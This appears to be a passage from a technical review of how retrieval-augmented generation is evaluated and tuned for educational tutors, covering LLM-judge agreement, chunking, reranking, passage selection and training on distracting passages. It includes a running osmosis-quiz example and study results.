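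In this example, RAGChecker counts the true statement about roots as incorrect because the reference omits it. Passage E probably includes the fact that the membrane lets water through, which is in the reference. That fact alone would make E "relevant" and change the scores to 40% for relevant passages and 0% for irrelevant ones.

Ru and colleagues tested eight systems built from 2024 models on 4,162 questions in ten subject areas. Their main result was that noise from relevant passages accounted for 26% to 37% of all statements, compared with 4% to 6% for irrelevant passages. They conclude that generators rely on a relevant passage as a whole and make little use of irrelevant ones. But the higher figures probably include some true details missing from the references, and many distracting passages may count as relevant. The low figures for irrelevant passages therefore do not show that passages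 like E are harmless.

### RAGAS scores in three university courses

*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* uses these scores to test whether a tutor designed for a machine learning course would work in an undergraduate programming course and a psychology course. The researchers, at Abertay University in Dundee, ran RAGAS on 660 questions from the three courses.

| Course | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy | Context precision | Context recall |
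|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Programming | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Psychology | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

As in the advising study, answer relevancy stayed high where faithfulness was low. The researchers suggest that faithfulness was low because the course documents had gaps and because the tutor's instructions, having been tuned only on machine learning, suited psychology poorly.

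The two context scores need more caution. Context recall is the share of statements in a reference answer that the retrieved passages support. LEA had no human-written references, so the researchers used the tutor's own answers instead. They acknowledge that this measures only whether the retrieval and the answer are consistent. In the osmosis example, the order E, A, C, B, D has a context precision of 0.5 with a correct reference. If the tutor answers from E and that wrong answer becomes the reference, E counts as the only useful passage. Since E is ranked first, the mistake raises context precision to 1.

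The researchers also suggest a way to use the scores without a reference. A second set of questions would be written from the course documents instead of the learning objectives, so the documents would contain the answers. If the tutor did much worse on an objective than on this second set, the documents may not cover that topic.

### Checking whether the answer is right

Exact match, which Pandey used, is the strictest test of correctness because a reply must have the same wording as the accepted answer, although software usually ignores capitals and punctuation. If the accepted answer is "to the concentrated side", then "towards the side with more dissolved salt" scores 0. The looser rule that Amiraz and colleagues used gives a score of 1 to any reply that contains the accepted answer, even "not to the concentrated side". Both rules work for a letter in a multiple-choice test but not for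 an explanation or a new quiz question, so developers ask experts or a language model to judge those.

Experts do not always agree either. In the study of the exam-rules chatbot, three people rated 43 replies from 0 to 2. They gave identical scores in 90% of cases when judging whether the documents supported the reply, but in only 56% when judging whether the reply was correct. Raters can check support by comparing two texts, but to judge correctness they may also have to decide how much a missing detail matters.

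### How far judges agree with people

Judges seem to do best when they have an accepted answer to compare with. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on whether a reply was right in 96% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. The annotators agreed with one another slightly less often (94%, kappa 0.87). However, the annotators saw the judge's decision before making their own, which probably raised the agreement. A separate check on a random sample gave a kappa of only 0.61.

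Farinas and colleagues found much weaker agreement between GPT-5.4 and human raters on their chatbot, which ran on a compressed 3-billion-parameter model. Kappa for correctness was 0.14, and GPT-5.4, used as the judge, gave a higher average score than the raters did (1.44 compared with 1.24 out of 2). Kappa rose to 0.46 for an uncompressed version run on an outside service. The raters' correctness scores were also clearly higher for that version, while the judge's rose much less. The two versions differed in other ways, so compression may not be the cause. Still, a school that relied on this judge to test this compressed local model would have underestimated its errors.

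High agreement can also mean little when almost every item gets the same score, as happened in Chu and colleagues' test of short-answer grading. The same problem arose when Rehman and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with those of two annotators on 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a policy document and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o-mini and the annotators agreed on the faithfulness of 90% to 93% of statements, but kappa was only 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30 for the three documents because they seldom marked the same statements as unsupported. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.60 to 0.75.

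A shortage of bad answers may also explain why a judge agreed with people less on faithfulness than on answer relevance in *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.78. People rated faithfulness 4.78 out of 5 on average, which left little variation for the judge to match. A test of whether a judge can detect noise-related errors therefore needs plenty of answers that contain them.

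The results also depend on which model is the judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with an annotator on whether individual sentences in summaries were faithful to their sources. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

Scores that look reliable for single answers may still rank systems badly. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), RAGAS faithfulness scores for 50 answers correlated with those of two experts at above 0.77, although the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.96. The researchers also ranked twelve system designs, once by RAGAS scores and once by having language models choose between pairs of answers. The two rankings correlated at −0.36. A developer who picked a design for its small lead under one method might have picked a different one under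 the other.

Teaching quality is harder to judge than support. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between a model's ratings of tutoring responses and those of eight experienced mathematics tutors. In *BenGER* (2026), which covers solutions to German law problems, an automated judge's correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings for solutions written by people, but only 0.62 for solutions written by language models. The lower figure is more relevant here because AI-generated teaching material is also written by language models.

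Some errors made by automatic evaluators are predictable. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) lists known biases towards longer texts, towards the first option in a comparison and possibly towards models from the same developer. If irrelevant passages make a lesson text longer, an evaluator may score it higher for its length. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) found that automatic evaluators often gave fairly high marks to almost nonsensical answers that stayed close to the subject. An answer based on a distracting passage would usually stay close to the subject too, so it might also get high marks.

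### Level, scope and purpose

None of the usual scores measures whether a text suits a particular class, so a question on chemical potential could pass them all and still be unsuitable. To detect this, someone has to supply a standard that neither the request nor the passages contain, such as a syllabus, a list of what the class has covered or the aim of the lesson.

Some researchers write that standard into a rubric. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), an expert writes a model answer to each student's question, and a judge gives other answers 0 to 5 points for how well they cover its main teaching points. The researchers adjusted and checked the judge against an expert's scores for 100 answers. The scores partly reflect whether an answer serves its purpose, since a correct reply that omits the main point scores low. However, a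 reply that covered every point and then added a page of material the student didn't need might not lose points.

A list of pass-or-fail criteria can deal with such additions directly. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) uses one to check whether AI tutors avoid particular faults in a conversation. Its judge matched human annotators at least 80% of the time on every criterion. For the osmosis quiz, a teacher might ask whether a student who had read only the class textbook could answer the question, and whether the class knew the words in every option. These criteria would rule out a question based on D, however well D supported it.

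Automatic scores for how well material fits a course are hard to validate. In a simulation, a language model gave LEA's quiz questions 0.75 for alignment with the course's learning objectives, below the researchers' target of 0.80. Eight students later used LEA, and all rated its quiz questions as well aligned. The students may not be good judges of alignment, and five had used LEA only once or twice, so it is unclear which assessment was more accurate. The teachers who rated TeachMateGPT's questions for fit with the curriculum were better qualified to judge, but teachers' time limits how many questions a project can check this way.

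### A small test for a school or developer

Ju and colleagues tested their generator with no passages and with an ideal set of passages, two baselines that a school could copy. The generator covered 27% of the sub-questions on one set of requests and 21% on the other without passages, 65% and 62% with the ideal set, and 45% and 46% with the best real searches. Comparing these results shows how much retrieval helps and how much better search could add. Extra runs with distracting and repeated passages would show how much each kind of noise reduces coverage.

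A teacher could start with about 30 real requests and mark a passage that answers each one. The developer would then run every request four times with the same model and instructions.

| Passages in the prompt | Osmosis example | What a comparison with the first row measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer passage alone | A | – |
| Answer passage and two distracting passages | A, C, E | Cost of distracting material |
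| Answer passage and two repeats | A, B and a second copy of A | Cost of repetition |
| None | – | Benefit of having the right passage |

The distracting passages should come from the system's own search results, since those are the ones its users will encounter. The highest-ranked passages that the teacher marks as unhelpful are a good choice. Using passages of similar length in the second and third rows keeps prompt length from skewing the comparison. The answer passage should come first in some prompts and last in others.

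The teacher then marks all the outputs in random order, without knowing which passages each one came from. Each output should get one mark for correctness and another for whether the class could use it. For quizzes, the teacher also needs to check the wrong options, because related passages may improve them while making the answer key less reliable.

With 30 requests, only a large difference is good evidence that the added passages had an effect. Suppose 26 outputs are correct with the answer passage alone and 21 with distracting passages added. If seven outputs went from correct to incorrect and two went the other way, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. If five became incorrect and none became correct, it would do so about 6% of the time. Running each request several times would show how much the outputs vary when the passages stay the same, but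 testing whether the result holds across the course would take more requests.

Running the model without passages can show whether retrieval is needed at all. In the advising study, the model refused 70 of 75 answerable questions when it had no syllabuses, so the system clearly needed them. A model that writes equally good osmosis questions with and without passages may not need retrieval for that topic.

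A fifth run with the system's ordinary search results helps locate the fault. If its outputs are much worse than those from the answer passage alone, but adding distracting passages did little harm, the search is probably failing to retrieve the answer passage.

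## Choosing which passages reach the model

When a search misses the answer passage or returns it among misleading ones, developers can change how the software splits the documents, which passages it searches, how it ranks the results and how many it passes to the generator. Any of these steps can also remove the answer passage. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore recommends tracking whether that passage is still in the final prompt, as well as whether the answer is right. Most measurements of these methods use questions about Wikipedia and news articles, and only a few use course material.

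### Cutting along the structure of the textbook

Software that cuts a textbook every 1,000 characters can separate a definition from its example, or join the end of the page on diffusion to the start of the page on osmosis. Cutting at headings avoids the second problem and reduces the first. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of chemistry texts, describes a procedure that uses rules to find the headings, merges very short sections with a neighbour, and makes any further cuts within sections.

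The best passage length depends on the text. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *The Effect of Text Chunk Size on Retrieval-Augmented Generation Performance*, searched a mathematics textbook with 100 prompts written by ChatGPT. Paragraphs gave the best results, closely followed by sentences, while whole chapters were too broad. In a narrative text, sentences did far better than anything longer. These results cover only the search, so they don't show which length leads to better answers.

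More elaborate ways of splitting texts into passages do not necessarily help. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer, 2026) compared three methods on 13 student theses. Passages of about 150 words, split either at a fixed length or at natural breaks in the text, led to better answers than groups of sentences with similar meanings. The groups had a target length of only three sentences, which may explain part of the difference. The automatic faithfulness check also failed in 44% of cases.

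Overlap between neighbouring passages protects sentences near a cut, but *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that it also produces redundant results. An alternative is parent-child retrieval, in which the software searches small passages, then gives the generator the larger section each one came from. If two small passages come from the same section, that section needs to appear in the prompt only once. The drawback is that the larger section brings back some of the surplus text the small passages left out. The developers of an assistant for an astronomical observatory plan to test this method, according to *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026).

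An easier improvement is to keep the title and headings with each passage. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) gave five models three retrieved paragraphs from research papers, with or without the titles, abstracts and section structure around them. On 38 answerable questions, the structured version raised the scores of four models by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered the fifth model's score by 0.04. The sample is small, but keeping the title and headings adds only a few words per passage. In the osmosis example, a heading such as "Water treatment" could help the generator recognise that passage E is about another process.

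### Deciding what the search covers

Labels attached during indexing let the software exclude passages before it compares vectors. Dai and colleagues recommend storing details such as the publisher and date, so that users can limit a search to trusted or current sources. A school could add the course, the year group, the edition and the type of passage. Limiting the osmosis search to material for 13-year-olds would remove D, the university text. Similarity scores cannot reliably filter it out.

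A strict filter can also discard the answer passage. If each passage has labels for course, year group and type, each label is right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, then all three labels are right for 0.95³ = 86% of passages. A filter that requires all three to match would discard about one answer passage in seven before the search began. When software chooses passages by type, it may also misidentify what the student wants, as in the French database course. A safer design keeps the filters on the most important labels and drops the others if too few passages remain.

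Sometimes the collection needs more material. *Improving AI assistants embedded in short e-learning courses with limited textual content* (Marciniak, Kubis and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for a three-to-four-hour introductory machine learning course. The course text was deliberately brief, so the researchers added Wikipedia articles defining its key concepts to the assistant's collection and left the course itself unchanged. Fourteen students who had taken the course supplied 94 questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered them, and three raters judged the answers.

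| Collection and ranking | Adequate | Not adequate | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course text | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Course text and definitions | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Course text and definitions, reranked | 55% | 31% | 14% |

The definitions raised the share of adequate answers by 6 points, and reranking added another 2. Both gains are small, and the raters often disagreed (kappa between 0.14 and 0.26), but the result suggests that a short glossary is worth trying before any complicated selection method. A glossary the teacher writes for the class would also avoid a weakness of encyclopaedia articles, which may define a term differently from the course or at too high a level.

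### Keyword and vector search together

Many systems run a keyword search alongside the vector search and merge the results. The two kinds of score are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists:

fused score = 1 / (60 + rank in keyword search) + 1 / (60 + rank in vector search)

A passage ranked third in both lists scores 2/63 = 0.0317, while one ranked first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. The method therefore favours passages that do fairly well in both searches. *SciRet* (2026), a study of retrieval from scientific texts, calls this combination a strong default when computing power is limited, because the two searches find complementary evidence.

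Fusion offers little protection against passage E, which may rank highly in both lists.

### Reranking

A passage's vector exists before anyone asks a question, so it cannot reflect what a particular request needs. A cross-encoder processes the request and one passage together and scores the pair. As *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (2026) explains, this allows every token in the request to be compared with every token in the passage. A good cross-encoder might detect that "osmosis" in passage E always follows "reverse". Scoring every passage in a large collection this way would take too long, so the software reranks only the top results, often 20. On US public health policy documents, reranking improved faithfulness by 28% relative to a basic system.

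Another option is a list-wise reranker, a language model that receives all the candidates at once and writes out their order. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) compared both kinds of reranker. On a standard web-search test, both raised NDCG from 0.49 with keyword search to 0.71. The researchers then put them into a complete system that answered 500 questions from PDF documents, with five passages in each prompt. They ran the system first with the original documents and then after adding revised versions that contradicted some of them.

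| Order of passages | Answer passage in top five | Correct, original documents | Correct, with contradictory revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 89.0% | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| Cross-encoder | 76.8% | 58.2% | 54.0% |
| List-wise reranker | 96.0% | – | 65.6% |

The cross-encoder made answers worse by 7 to 9 points because it often moved the passage containing the answer out of the top five. The list-wise reranker improved on vector search by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. One likely reason these results differ from the web-search test is that vector search left much less room for improvement than keyword search. Some passages also covered two unrelated topics, but the cross-encoder did worse even on passages mostly about one topic.

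Other results are just as mixed. In *SciRet*, a cross-encoder trained on web searches cut precision at 5 from 0.600 to 0.404, and to 0.368 with a larger collection. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a mathematics textbook, reranking helped some retrievers and harmed others. *A Systems-Level Analysis* reports hardly any effect from a reranker that, like the original search, relied on embedding similarity, so its scores probably added little to those of the search.

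Training a model to rerank passages can make a large difference to answer correctness. In *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026), a Llama 3 model trained for reranking led to an answer correctness score of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary cross-encoder. The comparison covers only the two rerankers, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary one was better than no reranking.

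The delay from reranking depends mostly on the hardware. *RAGMark* (2026) measured about 24 milliseconds for ten passages on a graphics processor. Zahweh and colleagues' cross-encoder took 3.7 seconds for 20 passages on a laptop without one, and their list-wise reranker took 1.6 seconds through an outside service and cost 37 cents per thousand requests. Reranking can save time if the system then sends fewer passages to the model. In *RAGMark*, the shorter prompts cut the wait for the first word of the answer by 49% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

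### How many passages to keep

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that with the same reranker, the best number of passages was one for one set of questions and ten for another.

A score threshold keeps only passages that score above a minimum. Suppose the five osmosis passages have these similarity scores with the request: A 0.90, B 0.88, C 0.76, D 0.70 and E 0.62. A minimum of 0.65 removes E, and a minimum of 0.75 also removes D. But if E's frequent use of "osmosis" raises its score to 0.80, no minimum can remove E without also removing C. A vaguely worded request may lower every score, and the same minimum could then leave the prompt with no passages.

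Zahweh and colleagues tested a rule that cuts each request's list at the first sharp drop in score, while keeping between two and ten passages. Their first setting was too loose on the web-search test, where it found no such drop among the first ten passages for 84 of 97 requests and so kept all ten. A stricter setting selected better passages on that test but did not improve answers in the complete system, where 52.4% were correct, compared with 54.0% when the system always kept five passages. The loose setting did better (57.8%) because it kept almost nine passages on average. All three results used the cross-encoder's order, so the longer list probably recovered some answer passages that the cross-encoder had ranked too low.

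### Removing near-duplicates

Duplicate removal usually starts with the share of words, or short word sequences, that two passages have in common:

Jaccard similarity = items in both passages / items in either passage

Comparing every pair of passages in a large collection would be slow. MinHash speeds this up by converting each passage into a short list of numbers. The share of matching numbers in two lists approximates the Jaccard similarity of the two passages. The software treats pairs above a threshold, such as 0.8, as duplicates and keeps one passage from each pair. Reworded copies share few exact sequences, so some systems compare embeddings instead.

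Both methods can mistake a different fact for a repeated one. If two pages each contain 100 different words and share 99 of them, their Jaccard similarity is 99/101 = 0.98. The one word that differs could be "dilute" on a misprinted worksheet and "concentrated" in the textbook. Duplicate removal would keep one page and discard the other without checking which was right.

Zahweh and colleagues tried a more careful check. GPT-4o-mini compares each new passage with similar ones already in the collection, and a person settles any contradiction. The model detected 79% of the contradictions in their PDF test. Those it missed were typically between passages that differed in only one name or number. When the researchers simulated a person who always chose correctly, the share of affected questions with a contradictory passage in the prompt fell from 85% to 18%. Accuracy on those questions rose from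 61.0% to 63.5%, though the increase could be due to chance.

The direct benefit of removing duplicates seems small when the collection has few of them. In *Cutting Redundant Knowledge for Effective RAG*, Lee, Tan and Teo applied three methods to a million short statements of common knowledge and removed 2% to 4% of them. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every test, and not at all with MinHash. The tests used very small models and simple multiple-choice questions. A course that repeats the same definition in its textbook, slides and transcripts would have more to remove. The results for TeachMateGPT's redundancy step don't show how much that would help, because the size of the step's effect is in doubt.

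### Selecting for variety

Duplicate removal makes a yes-or-no decision about each pair. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) instead weighs a passage's similarity to the request against its similarity to the passages already chosen:

MMR(p) = λ × sim(p, request) − (1 − λ) × highest sim(p, s)

Here p is a candidate passage and s stands for each passage already chosen. The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1, the score depends only on similarity to the request, and lower values give more weight to variety. The software chooses the highest-scoring passage, recalculates the scores, and repeats until it has enough passages.

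Take the invented similarities from the threshold example, and suppose the prompt has room for two passages. Passage A comes first because it is the most similar to the request. These are the scores for second place:

| Passage | Similarity to request | Similarity to A | MMR, λ = 0.9 | MMR, λ = 0.7 | MMR, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: slide repeating A | 0.88 | 0.96 | **0.70** | 0.33 | −0.04 |
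| C: diffusion | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.62 | **0.35** | 0.08 |
| D: university text | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| E: water treatment | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.31 | **0.11** |

At λ = 0.9, the penalty for repetition is too weak to keep the slide out of second place. At 0.7, the slide scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.96 = 0.33 and loses to the page on diffusion. This suits a quiz because the generator gets both the definition and material for a plausible wrong option. At 0.5, the water-treatment page wins with 0.5 × 0.62 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.11. It is the least similar to the request but also the least similar to A, and the formula rewards difference from A whether that difference is useful variety or a change of subject.

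Even with λ = 0.7, E would take second place if the retriever gave it a similarity of 0.80, because its score would rise to 0.44. The number of places also matters. With three places and λ = 0.7, the slide would return in third place (assuming that no candidate is more similar to C than to A), because the only alternatives are D and E. Setting a minimum similarity before applying MMR would exclude some off-topic passages, but not a high-scoring page on reverse osmosis.

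Varied passages help more when a text has to cover several points, and there is some evidence that different sources help even with one fact. Li and Yu, in *Submodular Evidence Selection for Grounded Answer Generation in TREC RAG 2025*, describe four systems that started from the same 100 passages per request. The systems that added passages one at a time, choosing each for its new material, best covered the necessary facts. They also wrote the answer differently from the simplest system, so the selection may not explain the whole gain.

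### Choosing passages as a set

MMR measures repetition but not whether the chosen passages are enough for the task. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting from Ranking to Set Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SetR, to choose passages as a set. SetR lists the information the question requires, finds passages that supply each item, and selects the combination with the clearest and most varied coverage. It can choose any number of passages.

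The researchers compared it with other methods on four sets of questions that require facts from more than one document. Every method started with the same 20 passages from a vector search, and the same model wrote the answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Average passages used | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | MultiHopRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 5 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 7.4 | 41.8 |
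| Cross-encoder | 5 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 8.1 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o as list-wise reranker | 5 | 33.9 | 34.4 | 9.4 | 45.7 |
| SetR | 2.9 | 36.6 | 35.4 | 10.8 | 47.1 |

SetR scored 3 to 7 points higher than vector search and 1 to 3 points higher than GPT-4o. Better training alone does not seem to explain the advantage, because when GPT-4o was used for both methods, selecting a set of passages still beat ranking them by 1 to 5 points on all four sets of questions.

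The reasoning adds delay, because SetR produced about 317 tokens for each HotpotQA question before the generator could start. A version without reasoning produced about 11 tokens and scored slightly higher on HotpotQA (36.7). It scored up to 1 point lower on MuSiQue and MultiHopRAG, but its shorter delay may make it the better choice for a live course assistant.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *OptiSet*. Their selector raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 33.2% with the top three passages to 38.8%, using 2.3 passages on average. But the best reranker they tested reached 38.0%, a difference of four answers out of 500. *From Ranking to Selection* (2025) describes another selector that picks passages one by one and stops when it judges the set sufficient.

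A simpler method adds the first passage to the question and searches again, so that the second search can find what the first passage lacks. Ko, Jiang and Cheng (2025) tested this in *Beyond Independent Passages* with up to two passages and a small, old generator.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 6.7% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Ordinary search | 22.2% | 32.3% | 12.8% |
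| Passage combination | 19.6% | 40.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary search, trained reranker | 22.8% | 42.3% | 18.9% |
| Passage combination, trained reranker | 23.3% | 42.9% | 19.5% |

Without training, combining passages helped on two sets of questions and hurt on the third. When the systems with and without combined passages both used a trained reranker, combining passages added only about half a point. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA therefore came from training the reranker to find passages that make the right answer more likely.

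These methods should suit a quiz on several topics or a revision guide better than a question about one definition. The gains may also depend on the generator. Li and Ouyang (2025), in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?*, found that selection matters more for weaker models and more ambiguous tasks. No selector can recover a passage that the first search missed.

### Estimating each passage's influence

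Deng and colleagues measured a passage's usefulness by removing it:

influence of passage p = v(all passages) − v(all passages except p)

In this formula, v measures how well the generator does with a given set of passages. Suppose v is 0.6 for the osmosis question with all five passages and 0.8 without E. The influence of E is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so removing E helps. But A and B both contain the definition, so if removing either one alone leaves the score at 0.6, each has an influence of zero. A rule that keeps only passages with positive influence would then discard both passages and lose the definition. Deng and colleagues avoid this by removing duplicates first.

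A live system can't calculate influence directly, because that requires knowing the right answer and running the generator an extra time for each passage. The researchers therefore trained a small model to predict influence. The table shows results with Llama 3 8B. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the other two give F1 scores for shared words, from 0 to 100.

| Text given to the generator | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | ASQA (long answers) |
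|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 52.9 | 24.3 | 31.3 |
| All retrieved passages | 37.0 | 62.4 | 41.0 | 34.7 |
| Chosen by cross-encoder | 39.1 | 64.2 | 42.0 | 34.0 |
| Chosen by predicted influence | 42.5 | 69.6 | 47.5 | 34.8 |
| Chosen by true influence | 45.8 | 72.0 | 48.3 | 35.7 |
| Summary of the passages | 32.9 | 58.8 | 39.9 | 34.0 |

On the first three sets, choosing passages by predicted influence scored 5 to 7 points higher than using every passage and 3 to 6 points higher than choosing with the cross-encoder. It gained almost nothing on long answers, which are the closest of the four to lesson text. Even choosing by true influence added only 1 point there.

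The paper's reported average improvement of 15% over leading methods overstates its advantage over the strongest competing methods. With Llama 3, its lead over the best one was less than 4 points on all eight tasks, and on three it had no lead. The selector also needs training for each kind of task, which few schools could provide. However, with ten retrieved passages from Natural Questions, selecting and answering took only 253 milliseconds, compared with 320 for a system that used every passage.

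### Trimming passages

Even a good passage may contain only two useful sentences. Trimming software keeps those and deletes the rest, or writes a short summary of all the passages. For the osmosis question, it could reduce a page on plant roots to the definition of osmosis and the direction in which water moves.

The last row of the influence table shows the risk of shortening passages. Summaries from a method called RECOMP produced fewer correct answers than the full passages, by about 4 points on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A version of RECOMP that selects text instead of rewriting it scored even lower on Natural Questions, at 29.9. Both versions probably removed details that the generator needed. On some other tasks, the summaries helped slightly.

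When compression drops a condition or an exception from a textbook passage, a careful statement can become a false general rule. Jiang and colleagues also warn that compression can make information harder to trace to its source. A student who follows a citation should find the same words that the generator received, so keeping whole sentences from the original is safer than summarising them. Trimming can also delete nearby facts that a quiz needs for its wrong options.

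### Passing on the whole chapter

Many current models can read a whole chapter at once, so there is no need to choose passages from it. This is most practical when a teacher already knows which chapter the quiz or lesson should cover. If the teacher chooses the class textbook's chapter on transport in plants, the model gets the definitions with their examples and surrounding explanations, without the university text or the water-treatment page.

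Banerjee and colleagues' results show why this can work better than search. Each of their questions about news articles required two to four facts. The top ten passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. With those passages, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 60%, 48% and 44% of 50 questions correctly. When the models received all the articles containing the needed facts, plus 20 others, they answered 86%, 82% and 78% correctly.

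That comparison favours the long prompts, because the researchers made sure those prompts contained the evidence, while the search had to find it among 609 articles. A fairer test used the same 11 research papers for both methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher with the full papers than with the better of the two three-paragraph versions. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.67 with the full papers and 0.54 with retrieved paragraphs. These figures again come from only 38 questions, and retrieving more paragraphs might have narrowed the gap.

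Sourati and colleagues got a similar result with newer models, which lost less accuracy from reading entire documents than from receiving only three retrieved pages.

*U-NIAH* (2025) advises against long prompts for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and recommends retrieval instead. Even a little retrieved text may be too much for smaller models. In *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (2025), adding the two most similar blocks from biology textbooks lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on biology exam questions from 41.0% to 33.0%.

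Passing the model a whole chapter also costs more than passing it selected pages. Chen and colleagues' five-page searches returned about 3,700 tokens, or roughly 750 a page, so a 20-page chapter of similar text would have about 15,000. The difference hardly matters for one quiz, but for the 1,889 queries that students sent to the Trinity assistant in seven weeks, whole chapters would use about 28 million tokens instead of 7 million. A course assistant also still needs a search to find the right chapter.

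A teacher who includes a whole chapter in the prompt should put the request after it, because some models in Zhang and colleagues' tests answered the wrong exercise when the request was in the middle of a long prompt.

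## Making the model ignore poor passages or decline to answer

Even a careful search will sometimes put an irrelevant passage, such as the page on reverse osmosis, into the prompt, or find nothing that answers the request. The result then depends on the generator and whoever checks its output. Most evidence on generators comes from short factual questions. The evidence on human reviewers comes from education, but none of it concerns quiz questions.

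### Training on poor passages

Models may be easy to distract partly because their training included little retrieved text. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes this argument to Yoran and colleagues, who tested it in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023). They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, training the finished model further on a small set of examples that each paired a question with relevant or irrelevant passages. Given the top search result, the tuned model scored 45.7 on Natural Questions, while the untuned Llama-2-70B scored at most 42.4. Without retrieval, the larger model had been ahead by 4.3 points.

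Training on irrelevant examples helped mainly when the model received an irrelevant passage. Compared with the model that trained on these examples, a version that trained only on top search results scored an average of 0.2 points lower when it received a top result and 3.2 points lower when it received a random one.

Amiraz and colleagues trained models on harder examples. They paired each of 800 questions from Natural Questions with five passages. In half of the "hard" training prompts, one passage contained the answer and the other four were the most distracting ones they could find or write. In the other half, all five passages were distracting and none contained the answer. For comparison, they also trained models on ordinary search results, with and without reranking. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WebQA, a question set the models had not trained on.

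| Training | Llama-3.2-3B: answer passage missing | Llama-3.2-3B: present | Llama-3.2-3B: all | Llama-3.1-8B: missing | Llama-3.1-8B: present | Llama-3.1-8B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 54.4 | 41.9 | 19.0 | 53.8 | 40.6 |
| Search results | 20.7 | 55.1 | 42.1 | 28.4 | 59.9 | 48.0 |
| Reranked results | 20.3 | 54.1 | 41.3 | 30.4 | 59.6 | 48.6 |
| Hard passages | 35.0 | 58.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 | 59.7 | 51.0 |

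The paper's abstract reports a gain of "up to 7.5%" over models trained on conventional search results. This figure is the difference of about 7.5 points between the smaller model's scores of 42.1 and 49.7. The larger model gained 2 to 3 points over the better conventional training on three of the four test sets and lost slightly on the fourth. A third of the test prompts were built the same way as the hard training set, which favours that method. However, the gains on prompts without an answer passage appeared in all three parts of the test.

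Most of the improvement came from prompts without an answer passage. When the passage was present, hard training sometimes made the larger model less accurate. On Natural Questions, for example, it scored 59.8% instead of 63.2%. The training examples always gave the accepted answer as the target, even when no passage contained it, so the models learned to ignore the passages and answer from memory. That suits a general question-answering service, but a course assistant that should answer only from the set book needs training examples where the right response is to decline to answer.

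### Moving passages into the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and can correct mistakes along the way. Tang, Guo and Ni (2025), in *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to apply that self-correction to the retrieved passages. Their method, Passage Injection, inserts the passages into the model's reasoning text instead of the prompt, with a short instruction on using them, and the model continues from there. In their example, one passage contained the false claim that Northern Ireland is part of the United States. The model repeated the error under ordinary RAG but corrected it when the passage was in its reasoning.

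They also tested a version that put only the instruction into the reasoning and left the passages in the prompt. The scores are average F1 on four sets of questions, with five passages retrieved by keyword search.

| Model | No passages | Ordinary RAG | Instruction in reasoning | Passages in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.4 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
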